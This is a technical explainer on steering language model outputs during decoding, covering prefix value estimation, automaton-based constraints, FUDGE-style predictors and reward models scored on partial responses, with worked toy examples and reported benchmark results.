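Both variances are over responses that the base model might write to the same prompt, which keeps easy prompts from inflating the result. The share starts at 0%, because every response begins with the same value, and ends at 100%, when value equals reward. It never falls, because value is a martingale.

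Suppose a model always writes 50 words, each of them one token, and we test it on two instructions. The first is to write at least half of the words in French, which the base model does 50% of the time. Its first word is equally likely to be French or English, and the chance of success is then 96% if that word is French and 4% if it is English. The second instruction is to end with "Thanks". The model's last word is always "Thanks" or "Cheers", with equal probability whatever came before.

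The reward's variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in both cases. After one word, the value for French is 0.46 above or below its average of 0.5, so its variance is 0.46², or about 0.21. Suppose that after ten words the chance of success is always either 99% or 1%.

| Words written | Value for French | Share decided | Value for "Thanks" | Share decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.96 or 0.04 | 85% | 0.5 | 0% |
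| 10 | 0.99 or 0.01 | 96% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 49 | about 1 or 0 | about 100% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 50 | 1 or 0 | 100% | 1 or 0 | 100% |

No prefix can settle the French instruction before word 25, but the first word largely determines the outcome, so guidance has to act on that word. Exact guidance would start in French 96% of the time. For the sign-off, exact guidance would leave the first 49 words alone and then bar "Cheers". An outcome that stays open until the last token can therefore be very easy to control, if the software can recognise the right token when it comes. "Exactly one B" falls between the two, with 7% decided after the first token, 20% after the second and the rest at the third.

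No scorer that sees only the prefix can explain more of the variance than this share, because value is the best possible forecast by squared error. Sampling noise inflates estimates of the share from rollouts, because it can be mistaken for information from the prefix. With 32 rollouts per prefix, "Thanks" would appear to be about 3% decided at word 49, although the true figure is zero.

### Computing the chance of success with an automaton

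Software can track some instructions with a finite automaton, which is a short list of states with rules for moving between them as each token arrives. The current state records everything about the prefix that matters for the instruction. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that must contain "gets cold". The automaton has one state for no progress, one for when "gets" has just appeared, and one for when the whole phrase has appeared. The text meets the instruction if the automaton ends in the third state.

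The automaton for "exactly one B" also has three states: no B yet, one B, and two or more. In the toy model, where A and B are equally likely, we can work out the chance of success from each state by starting at the end and working backwards:

| Tokens left | No B yet | One B | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

Each entry is the average of two entries in the row above, one for writing A next and one for writing B. For example, with two tokens left and one B written, writing A leads to 1/2 and writing B leads to 0, so the entry is 1/4. Every zero is a dead end, and a mask that blocks the zeros guarantees success. Using the fractions as well gives exact guidance, which avoids the mask's preference for BAA. For 50 tokens, the table would have 51 rows, while there would be about a quadrillion possible strings.

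The calculation is this easy only because the toy model's probabilities never change. A real language model's probabilities depend on the whole prefix, so Ctrl-G, a method by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the model with a simpler surrogate for this one calculation. The surrogate is a hidden Markov model, which has a fixed set of internal states. The probabilities of each token and the next state depend only on the current state. The same backward calculation then works, with one entry for each pair of surrogate state and automaton state. Ctrl-G multiplies the real model's probabilities by the chance of success calculated from the surrogate.

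An inaccurate surrogate may worsen the wording, but the response still meets the instruction, because any continuation that would make this impossible still has a probability of zero. On a benchmark of sentences that must use three to five given concepts, Ctrl-G included all of them every time, while FUDGE did so 47% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also ran Ctrl-G on a model with 7 billion parameters and compared it with GPT-4, which had the instructions only in its prompt. When filling a gap in a story using given phrases and a set number of words, Ctrl-G always complied, while GPT-4 did so 27% of the time. Human raters also preferred Ctrl-G's insertions, though they rated GPT-4 higher at continuing a story.

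### Keeping track of the remaining tokens

Common masks block a token only if no valid ending of any length could follow it. A model writing JSON can therefore keep opening brackets until too few tokens remain to close them. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) instead block every token that leaves no valid ending within the remaining token budget. They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 requests that required it to call a software function, limiting each answer to 128 tokens.

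All the methods in the test wrote several drafts in parallel and regularly replaced unpromising drafts with copies of better ones. With four drafts, the ordinary mask produced valid JSON 95.3% of the time, and 16 drafts raised this only to 95.4%. The mask that counted the remaining tokens reached 100% in both cases. The model wrote 10% slower with this mask than without constraints, and 8% slower with the ordinary mask.

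Dang and colleagues then added success probabilities from a hidden Markov model, as in Ctrl-G. With 16 drafts, this method called the right function with the right arguments 71.6% of the time, against 69.7% for the ordinary mask. With the largest surrogate, however, it was ten times slower than unconstrained writing. On SQL queries, it did worse than the ordinary mask with a single draft (56.2% against 59.8%). With eight drafts it did better than the ordinary mask, but only 0.1 points better than the budget-aware mask, which counted tokens. On these tasks, a surrogate's probabilities may not be worth the extra time if a budget-aware mask is available.

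### Grammars and larger rulebooks

Programming languages allow brackets within brackets to any depth, which a fixed list of states can't track. Software usually describes these languages with a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text out of smaller parts. However, a model's tokens rarely line up with the grammar's symbols. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) addresses this by working out in advance which sequences of symbols each token could represent.

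Grammar-Aligned Decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims for the exact distribution, not just valid text. It uses expected future grammaticality, which is the value of a prefix when the instruction is to follow the grammar. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts by overestimating this value and lowers its estimates whenever a sample hits a dead end. It gets closer to the exact distribution with more samples, but *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that it slows down when there are many possible errors because it has to discover each one. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that it can take thousands of samples to start converging.

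Özgü and colleagues trained a correction for masks that also estimates future validity, and compared it with ASAp. After 100 samples, ASAp was still further from the exact distribution than a plain mask on 11 of 14 grammars. On a full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output, while the trained correction took three to four seconds. The correction is fast because the parser, the program that checks the grammar, already tracks which structures are incomplete. *GrammarRL* instead trains the language model itself to suit the grammar, which improved results by an average of 9.8 points when the model always picked the most likely allowed token.

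Newer tools check more than format. *AGDecode* (2026) aims to block code that would break selected safety rules of the C language, even if its grammar is correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that an automaton can, in principle, represent any precise rule about responses of limited length. It may need too many states to be practical, though. The rule "exactly 100 words" takes about a hundred states, but whether a response will meet it isn't settled until the end. Nobody knows how to write down the states for a balanced tone or a convincing portrayal of a ship's cook, so the chance of success has to be estimated with rollouts or a trained scorer.

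## How can a partial response be scored by its likely ending?

In a rollout approach, the base model finishes the same prefix many times. This needs no training and works for any instruction that software can check on a finished response. Trained scorers are much faster, but their accuracy depends on the training data and method.

### Finishing the response many times

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, point out that rollouts suit text unusually well, because software can return to any point in a response by feeding the prefix to the model again. The average reward of the rollouts is an unbiased estimate of the prefix's value, which means that it is neither too high nor too low on average. How far a single estimate is likely to be off depends on the true chance of success, *p*, and the number of rollouts, *n*:

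standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a 50% chance of success and 100 rollouts, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Halving it takes 400 rollouts.

Guidance takes a lot of computation because it needs an estimate for every candidate. With 50 candidates and 100 rollouts each, the base model has to write 5,000 endings before the software can choose one token. The endings get shorter as the response grows, but they still total about 25 million tokens for a 100-token response. Kazemnejad and colleagues cite speeds of up to 5,000 tokens a second for a model with 7 billion parameters on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, the response would take more than 80 minutes.

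Even then, the estimates might be too rough to rank the candidates. If two estimates each have a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of their difference is 7 points, and many real differences are smaller than that. In the maths solutions that Kazemnejad and colleagues studied, for example, most steps barely changed the chance of success. When that chance is near 50%, it takes 5,000 rollouts per candidate to reduce the standard error of a difference to one point.

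Rollouts can also miss rare successes. If a candidate has a 1% chance of success, 100 rollouts will all fail 37% of the time. Multiplying by the resulting estimate of zero bans a token that could have worked. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, states that software can safely discard a prefix only if a test has shown that no ending would succeed, and trained scorers generally don't guarantee this either.

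The survey also notes that value is the best possible score only when the software commits to one prefix and returns one ending. If it collects several finished responses and then picks the best, how much another attempt helps depends on the responses it already has. For example, a second safe but mediocre response adds little, while a risky prefix might add a lot.

Rollouts take less compute when they are run at fewer points. Kazemnejad and colleagues, who use rollouts to train a model rather than to steer it, compute one estimate per reasoning step and apply it to all the step's tokens. *TPPO* (2026) samples endings at a fixed set of positions along each response. The change in value between two positions then measures the combined effect of the tokens between them, but doesn't show whether any particular token helped or hurt.

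*ReST-RL* (2025) shortens the rollouts. The base model writes only the next step, a trained scorer rates the result, and the software averages several such ratings. This average varies less than an average over full rollouts because only one step is random. In the toy model that should write exactly one B, the reward of a full rollout from the start has a variance of 15/64, while the value after one letter has a variance of 1/64. Leaving aside the scorer's errors, the same precision takes a fifteenth as many samples. Averaging also cancels some of the scorer's random errors, but it can't correct a scorer that is consistently too optimistic about some kinds of text. The proof in *ReST-RL* assumes no such bias.

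### Learning from finished texts

FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, does without rollouts while the model is writing. It uses a future discriminator, a model trained to predict whether the finished text will have a given attribute, such as formality. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect finished texts, and label each one 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Cut each text off after every token, and give each of the resulting prefixes the label of the whole text.
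3. Train a small model to predict the label from the prefix.
4. At each step of writing, attach each of the base model's 200 most likely next tokens to the prefix, and run the predictor on all 200 results.
5. Multiply the base probabilities by these predictions, as in Bayes' rule, and sample a token.

Labelling an opening word by how its text ended can teach a predictor how likely a formal ending is, even though the word itself might be neither formal nor informal. Suppose 200 of the training texts begin with "Honestly" and 60 of them turn out to be formal. The predictor sees the same prefix 60 times with the label 1 and 140 times with the label 0, so its error is smallest when it predicts 30%, the share of formal endings. Generating 200 rollouts from "Honestly" would have estimated the same share. Most longer prefixes occur only once in the training data, so the predictor has to generalise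 from similar ones.

The number of training examples can be misleading. Taking every prefix of 10,000 texts of 100 tokens each produces a million examples but only 10,000 independent outcomes.

The predictor's estimate also depends on who wrote its training texts. A predictor trained on the base model's own writing estimates how likely the base model is to finish the text in the desired way, which is the probability Bayes' rule requires. One trained on human writing estimates how often people would do so, which may differ from the base model's rate.

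Yang and Klein acknowledge that FUDGE can't guarantee success, partly because its predictions are approximate and partly because it considers only the base model's top 200 tokens at each step. If the only token that could complete a rhyme ranks 201st, the guided model can't choose it. Even with this shortlist, a 100-token response takes 20,000 predictions. *ECO Decoding* (2025) describes a later design that adds a second output layer to the language model to score every token in the vocabulary at once.

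### Couplets, topics and formality

The second line of a couplet had to fit the metre, rhyme and end a sentence, so Yang and Klein trained a separate predictor for each requirement. They added the three predictors' log-probabilities to the base model's logits, which assumes that the requirements are independent given the prefix. The training data were 10 million samples from the base model, GPT2-Medium, and contained essentially no correct couplets. Training the predictors separately probably helped, because text without couplets can still contain examples of each property.

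The rhyme predictor uses both the prefix and the number of syllables left in the line. This let the guided model write "pretty" before "clear" in the couplet that had to rhyme with "fear". The line so far, "for this shall be the end. That's", had seven syllables, so "pretty" left one for the rhyme.

Here are the full results of the test on Shakespeare's sonnets:

| Source of the second line | Met all three requirements | Grammar score | Perplexity |
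|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium, unguided | 0% | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| GPT2-Medium, fine-tuned | 21% | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0% | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 45% | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded about twice as often as the fine-tuned model, which Yang and Klein trained to write text with a requested metre, rhyme and ending. The two had the same grammar score, but FUDGE's perplexity was higher. Perplexity is high when a separate language model gives the text a low probability, so some increase is hard to avoid when an instruction calls for unusual words. Shakespeare's lines had far higher perplexity, and they failed the automatic check more than half the time because it rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations. These scores are useful for comparing the programs, but they don't measure how good the poetry is.

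The topic experiment gives better evidence that looking ahead matters. One baseline added a fixed bonus to the logit of every word on a topic list, so it encouraged a listed word only when that word could come next. It often got stuck repeating words from the list. FUDGE's predictor estimated whether each listed word would appear anywhere in the rest of the text, which also raised the probability of tokens that led toward those words.

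Each method generated 420 passages of 80 tokens on seven topics, and crowdworkers compared them in pairs. They marked 75% of FUDGE's passages as on topic, compared with 49% of the bonus method's, and rated FUDGE's fluency at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the bonus method. In the comparison with PPLM, which favours listed words at the very next position, they marked 74% of FUDGE's passages and 45% of PPLM's as on topic. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate all its passages, while PPLM took a few hours.

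Guidance had a smaller effect on formality. When FUDGE guided a model translating transcribed Spanish conversations into English, an automatic formality score rose from 0.45 to 0.51. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. Many of the changes only corrected punctuation or capital letters. The small effect may be related to the training data, which consisted of English sentences about entertainment and music rather than output from the translation model. Having a second model rewrite the finished translations in a formal style raised the formality score to 0.96, but BLEU fell to 7.9 because the rewriting lost much of the original meaning.

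### Giving the instruction in words

FUDGE needs a new predictor for every new attribute. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (Zhang, Glass and He, 2022) removed this restriction with FUDGE-NL, whose predictor takes a written command along with the prefix and estimates whether the finished text will match the command.

The training examples came from news stories and Yelp reviews with known lengths and topics or sentiments. For a sports story, grammar rules might produce the command "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic." The software then made a false command by changing the topic, the length or both. It paired each command with prefixes of the story, labelling the true command 1 and the false one 0. The grammar rules could phrase the same request in many ways so that the predictor would not depend on particular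 wordings.

With familiar commands, FUDGE-NL met both the topic and length requirements in 91% of news stories, compared with 88% for ordinary FUDGE. It met both the sentiment and length requirements in 64% of reviews, compared with 56% for ordinary FUDGE. The improvement probably didn't come from using language, because a third version that kept the fixed list of attributes but trained its predictor on yes-or-no questions, as FUDGE-NL does, reached 92% on news and 81% on reviews.

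FUDGE-NL handled new wordings fairly well. On 20 handwritten command templates that it had not seen in training, it succeeded on 83% of news stories, compared with 66% for a version trained on 40 fixed templates instead of the grammar rules.

When the training data left out one of the four news topics, FUDGE-NL wrote about that topic only 4% of the time when asked to, compared with 93% for the topics it had seen. The base model's training data also lacked the missing topic, and without guidance it wrote about that topic less than 1% of the time, so guidance had very little to amplify. Training the base model on all four topics, while still hiding one from the predictor, raised the success rate to 20%.

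The predictor was also less reliable when a command combined requirements it had seen only separately, such as sports and length. Success fell from 91% to 55% on news and from 64% to 5% on reviews. A model fine-tuned to follow the commands directly lost only one or two points, although it started lower, at 61% and 55%. All these models were versions of GPT-2 Small, and a larger predictor would probably understand unfamiliar commands better. Even so, a developer who writes instructions in plain language should test the predictor on requests that differ from its training data.

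### Later tests of early methods

The early results call for some caution because research groups tested their methods differently. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran 12 older systems on the same prompts and scored them with the same classifiers. Most did worse than their original papers had reported. The 12 included several methods related to FUDGE, but not FUDGE itself. DExperts, which steers GPT-2 by comparing two additional language models, produced the requested sentiment only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

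GeDi, another method that shifts GPT-2's token probabilities, did much better. It produced the right sentiment 91% of the time and the right topic 84%. Llama 2 70B Chat, a far larger model that received the instruction in its prompt, scored 86% on sentiment and 53% on topic.

FUDGE itself has had a more recent test, with a larger base model. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, wanted a chatbot that could hold a conversation in simple Japanese. They trained a predictor to estimate the difficulty of a whole sentence from its beginning, and used it to guide Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. Six students each talked to four versions of the chatbot without knowing which was which:

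| Method | Responses that students understood | How natural they seemed (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 39% | 5.7 |
| Detailed prompt with examples | 58% | 6.5 |
| Best of five responses | 58% | 7.5 |
| FUDGE | 83% | 7.3 |

Each student rated six responses per method, so FUDGE led the two methods in the middle by just nine responses. The best-of-five method was also fairly weak, because it ranked the responses with simple vocabulary lists. But the study shows that guidance can work on a much larger model than GPT-2 without making it sound unnatural. The chatbot's language became harder during the conversation with the prompts alone, but stayed at about the same level with FUDGE.

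Jin and colleagues used much stronger guidance than Bayes' rule would give. They weighted the predictor's logits by 0.8 and the base model's by 0.2, equivalent to a guidance strength of 4 at a temperature of 5. A temperature that high would normally make the text close to random. They suspect the text stayed fluent because they allowed only the base model's 50 most likely tokens at each step. When the predictor's weight went above 0.9, fluency fell sharply.

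### Predicting any reward

The prefix scorer that Mudgal and colleagues train for Controlled Decoding can also predict graded rewards. They compare two training methods that both reduce the squared difference between the scorer's output and a target.

The first, CD-FUDGE, uses the final reward as the target for every prefix of a response. Writing V for the scorer's output and r for the reward, the loss is:

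½ × the sum over all prefixes of (V(prefix) − r)²

This is FUDGE's labelling scheme with a number in place of a yes or no. The second method, CD-Q, uses the scorer's own prediction for one token later. For an unfinished prefix, the target is:

the sum over all next tokens of base probability × V(prefix plus token)

For a finished response, the target is the reward. The idea comes from the martingale property of value. During each update, the training software holds the target fixed and adjusts only the prediction for the current prefix.

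With CD-Q, information about the reward travels backwards from the end of the response. Here is how this works in the toy model that should write exactly one B, if the scorer gives every unfinished prefix 0 to begin with and each pass updates all the prefixes together:

| Prefix | True value | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3/8 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
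| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| AA, AB or BA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first pass corrects only the prefixes one letter from the end, and each later pass reaches one letter further back. In a real scorer, an update for one prefix also changes the scores of similar prefixes, which can speed up learning but also spread mistakes.

CD-FUDGE has the same target on average, although each reward it learns from is a single noisy outcome. After an opening A, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal chance. If the scorer outputs 0.6, the average squared error is 0.26. The gap between 0.6 and the true value of 0.5 contributes 0.01, and the randomness of the reward contributes the other 0.25. No prediction can reduce the error from randomness, so training can lower the loss only by moving the scorer's output toward 0.5.

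CD-FUDGE needs responses that the base model wrote, for the same reason FUDGE does. CD-Q can learn from responses from any source because its target includes the base model's probabilities, but the base model has to run throughout training to supply them.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that CD-FUDGE converges to the right scorer under certain assumptions. One assumption is, in effect, that training can't get stuck at a poor solution, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. For CD-Q, they cite a convergence proof for a slightly modified version. In practice, both scorers fell short of the reward they were trained to predict.

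### How accurate are trained scorers?

Mudgal and colleagues tested both scorers on pairs of responses to the same prompt, taken from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted how often each scorer gave the higher score to the response that people had preferred. CD-FUDGE did so 62.9% of the time and CD-Q 63.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The reward model that supplied the training targets did so 70.9% of the time.

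The responses in this test were complete, so a perfect scorer would have had nothing to forecast and would have matched the reward model. The eight-point shortfall is therefore due to imperfect training, which Mudgal and colleagues attribute to noisy data. Accuracy is probably even lower on unfinished responses. Mudgal and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check, which a scorer must pass but which doesn't guarantee reliable guidance. Both scorers still improved the model's responses when used to choose between blocks of text.

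When the reward was the length of the response, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's, even on complete responses. This is consistent with their training targets, since CD-FUDGE learns from the outcome of one ending, while CD-Q averages over every possible next token.

A scorer can predict success well on average without providing useful guidance. For example, it may do so by learning only that some maths problems are easier than others, in which case its scores can't distinguish a good next step from a bad one.

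Kazemnejad and colleagues found this kind of weakness in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a value model alongside the language model. On maths problems, the value models were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. Replacing them with rollouts produced more accurate language models, and training matched PPO's best results in as little as a third of the time. A developer can check a scorer in a similar way, by running rollouts from several continuations of the same prefix and comparing the resulting ranking with the scorer's.

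Value models from PPO have done better on other tasks. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, observed that developers usually discard these models after training, although they are designed to score unfinished text. Their method uses the value model to guide a tree search. Before choosing each token, the search explores promising continuations a few steps ahead, scores them with the value model, and favours the next token it visited most often.

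One test asked for positive continuations of negative prompts and negative continuations of positive ones. Compared with sampling from the same PPO-trained model, the search raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive text and 26 for negative text. Using the same value model to choose the best of 50 complete responses improved success little or not at all, so the search probably contributed a good deal to the gain. Sentiment may also be easier to predict than the correctness of a maths solution, because it is often visible in the words already written.

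Newer base models don't necessarily make value prediction easier. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tried Controlled Decoding on Llama 3 8B Instruct, training the scorer on ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts. With one reward model, the average reward fell quickly as they increased the guidance strength, even when the guidance was still weak, and they concluded that the scorer had failed to learn a meaningful estimate of the final reward. With another, the best setting raised the reward by only 0.06, which they considered indistinguishable from noise, and doubling the training data didn't help. Guided text can also drift from the responses a scorer learned from, a problem *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) addresses by refining the scorer over several rounds.

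## Can a reward model score individual tokens?

A reward model can score individual tokens if it has been trained on unfinished responses. Reward models are usually trained only on finished ones, so their scores for partial responses may be meaningless. Using one directly in the guidance formula would be convenient, because many developers already have a reward model that reflects people's preferences. Researchers have found several ways to make the token scores more useful, but none gives exact guidance.

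### Learning from pairs of finished responses

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a number, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the gap between the numbers into a probability:

P(first response preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(second reward − first reward))

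Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability this formula assigns to the annotator's choice. If the preferred response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes its reward up and the other response's reward down.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. Training therefore doesn't fix the general level of rewards for a prompt, and a response with a reward of 3 on one prompt may be worse than a response with a reward of 1 on another.

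Most reward models are language models with a new output layer. At each position, this layer produces a single number based on the text up to that point, instead of a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the number at the last token.

### What the loss leaves open

ARGS, a guidance method from 2024, uses an ordinary reward model to score unfinished responses during generation. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss and still give arbitrary scores to unfinished responses.

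The proof relies on token credit not being unique. Training fixes only the total reward for a finished response, and many sets of token rewards add up to that total.

Rashid and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all the reward falls on the last token. Until then, the base model writes as if it had no guidance, so running the reward model at each earlier step would waste computation.

This theorem describes what the loss allows, but a trained network could still give sensible scores. Rashid and colleagues checked this on 40 pairs of Reddit post summaries, some of them cut short. Two people judged which summary in each pair looked more promising, and the reward model's scores agreed with them on 80% of complete pairs but only 43% to 50% of shortened ones. This is weak evidence because there were only about ten pairs at each length.

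Nikulkov (2026) ran a much larger test in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, with seven reward models of different sizes and thousands of pairs of responses. The models identified the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time when given complete responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given the first half of each. With half responses, five of the seven models were within about two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing.

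### Partial scores that predict the final score

Another measurement seems to contradict this. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B answer 50 prompts from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored the responses after each block of 32 tokens, up to four blocks. The correlation between the partial score and the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 by the third. Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the scores, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Leaving ties aside, this means partial and final scores put two responses in the same order 71% of the time after the first block and 92% by the third.

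The type of reward model may explain the difference. Quamar and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3-large, a small model that reads a text as a whole and gives it a single score. It treats a 32-token opening much like a short complete answer, and its training data included complete answers. Nikulkov instead read the model's output at positions where training had never used it. However, Rashid and colleagues also used a DeBERTa model for their summaries, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

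The two tests also measured different things. A correlation across 50 prompts partly reflects which prompts tend to get high rewards, while Nikulkov's test compared responses to the same prompt, which is closer to what guidance needs. Quamar and colleagues also compared the reward model's early scores with its own final scores. If the model consistently overrates flattery, flattery in the first block will predict a high final score without making the answer any better.

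Finally, the third block ends at token 96 of at most 128, so the partial and final scores cover mostly the same text. The first block's correlation of 0.51 is more relevant to guidance, since the model still has most of the response to write at that point. With that correlation, the partial score accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the final score.

These prefix scores can still help. When Rashid and colleagues used ARGS to guide GPT2-large in summarising Reddit posts, the average reward rose from −0.11 to 1.57, so the prefix scores can't have been pure noise. But the theorem means that a developer can't count on this, and can't tell how good a reward model's prefix scores are from its accuracy on finished responses.

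### Giving prefixes the final label

The simplest fix is to train on prefixes as well. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a pair to the same length and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the two prefixes, treating the one from the preferred response as preferred. This applies FUDGE's way of labeling prefixes to comparisons. The prefix labeled as preferred may be no better than the other, but over many pairs the model learns which prefixes tend to belong to preferred responses.

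With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the gap between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response starting with the first prefix is preferred to one starting with the second. That probability depends on how responses in the preference data continue after each prefix, which may differ from how the base model would continue it.

Rashid and colleagues also work out what distribution the guided model samples from. For each length, the scores define a target distribution over openings of that length. An opening's target probability is its base probability times exp(λ × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The guided probability of a token is proportional to the target probability of the opening that ends with that token, divided by the target probability of the opening before it was added.

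If the targets for ten-token and 11-token openings came from one consistent model, the probability of a ten-token opening would equal the sum of the probabilities of all the 11-token openings that extend it. It generally doesn't, because each length has its own target. The guided model therefore doesn't sample from the distribution that reinforcement learning on finished responses aims for. Rashid and colleagues accept this mismatch to keep the method practical, since computing the exact probabilities requires a sum over every possible ending.

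On the Reddit summaries, prefix training raised the average reward to 2.36, from 1.57 with ARGS. Best-of-K with ten samples reached 2.2, and training the language model itself with PPO reached 2.41. On Anthropic's dialogue data, prefix training's improvement over ARGS (−0.88 against −0.97) was not statistically significant, and best-of-K scored far higher than both, at 0.17.

### Scoring a prefix by its best possible ending

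In a later paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out a flaw in inherited labels. Suppose the best response to a question and two poor ones begin with "Yes", while a mediocre one begins with "No". The preference data compare each "Yes" response with the mediocre one. The best response wins and the two poor ones lose, so "Yes" inherits one win and two losses and scores lower than "No".

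They raise a similar objection to expected reward. Suppose the base model is equally likely to follow one prefix with a response worth 6 or one worth −6, and always follows another prefix with a response worth 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so guidance favours the second prefix even though the best response starts with the first. They argue that a score meant to improve the base model shouldn't depend on which responses that model already tends to produce.

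Their method, FaRMA, scores a prefix by the reward of its best possible ending. Searching through all the endings would be impossible, so training enforces a local rule:

score(prefix) = the highest score(prefix plus token) over all possible next tokens

If this rule holds at every position, each prefix of the best finished response has the same score as the response itself. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on complete pairs and a squared penalty for breaking the rule. The reward model has one output for every token in the vocabulary, so it can score all the candidates in a single pass and find the highest score quickly. With ideal training, no prefix can outscore one that leads to the best response.

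The drawback of this guarantee is that a best-ending score ignores how likely the ending is, even if the base model would write it only once in a million attempts. The score also tends to be an overestimate, because it is the highest of many thousands of imperfect scores. The exact rule for graded rewards accounts for likelihood. In the example with 6, −6 and 4, it scores the risky prefix higher once λ exceeds about 0.34, and λ would have to be higher still if the good ending were much less likely.

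On Reddit summaries by Llama-3.2-1B, FaRMA reached an average reward of 2.05, compared with 0.98 without guidance, 1.46 for ARGS and 1.56 for prefix training with inherited labels. It wrote all the summaries in five minutes because it scores all the candidates at once, while the other two guidance methods took over half an hour. The higher reward may come from the best-ending rule or from the new architecture, since FaRMA changes both. On dialogue, with 50 test prompts, its lead over inherited labels (1.80 against 1.63) was within the margin of error.

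### Rewards as sums of log-probabilities

In GenARM, a method by Xu and colleagues, the reward model is a language model, and a response's reward is the sum of its token log-probabilities. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these sums, so it needs only the usual pairs of finished responses.

In GenARM, the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1 at every position. Xu and colleagues prove that, under this constraint, only one set of probabilities matches a given set of rewards for finished responses. This removes the freedom that the theorem on arbitrary prefix scores relies on. But preference data cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so how the model generalises still matters. When Xu and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, it gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" in a harmless answer and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in a harmful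 one.

GenARM chooses each token by multiplying the base model's probability for it by the reward model's probability raised to the power λ. It took 7 seconds to write 128 tokens, while a method that writes 20 more tokens after each of ten candidates before scoring them took 131 seconds. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, GenARM's responses beat those of ARGS 65% of the time and lost 26%. A GenARM reward model with 7 billion parameters also gave a 70-billion-parameter model more than 70% of the improvement that training the large model on preferences would have brought. In the same experiments, ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses grew longer, and Xu and colleagues had to lower its guidance strength from 1.5 to 0.4.

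Token scores of a similar kind come from models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO also applies the Bradley-Terry loss to a sum over tokens, but each term is a log-ratio:

token reward = β × log(trained model's probability ÷ base model's probability)

The constant β controls how far training can move the model. A token gets a positive reward if training made it more likely. (A log-ratio can also compare one model with and without an instruction in its prompt.) The ratio ties these rewards to a particular base model. GenARM trains its reward model without a base model, so developers can combine it with any language model that uses the same tokens.

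That flexibility makes the guidance less exact. When the reward model's probabilities match the rewards, they give equal weight to every possible ending of a prefix, however unlikely the base model is to write it. After ideal training, a DPO log-ratio weights the endings by the base model's probabilities, but it is exact only for that base model and the guidance strength used in training.

### Comparing the scores on the toy model

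The toy model, with a reward of 1 for exactly one B and 0 otherwise, shows how these scores differ. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula then prefer a correct string to an incorrect one 73% of the time. With ideal training, these are the odds of A over B as the first token:

| Prefix score | Odds at λ = 1 | Odds at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact guidance for this reward | 1.30 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
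| Expected reward | 1.28 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Inherited labels | 1.26 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Sum of log-probabilities (GenARM) | 1.30 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
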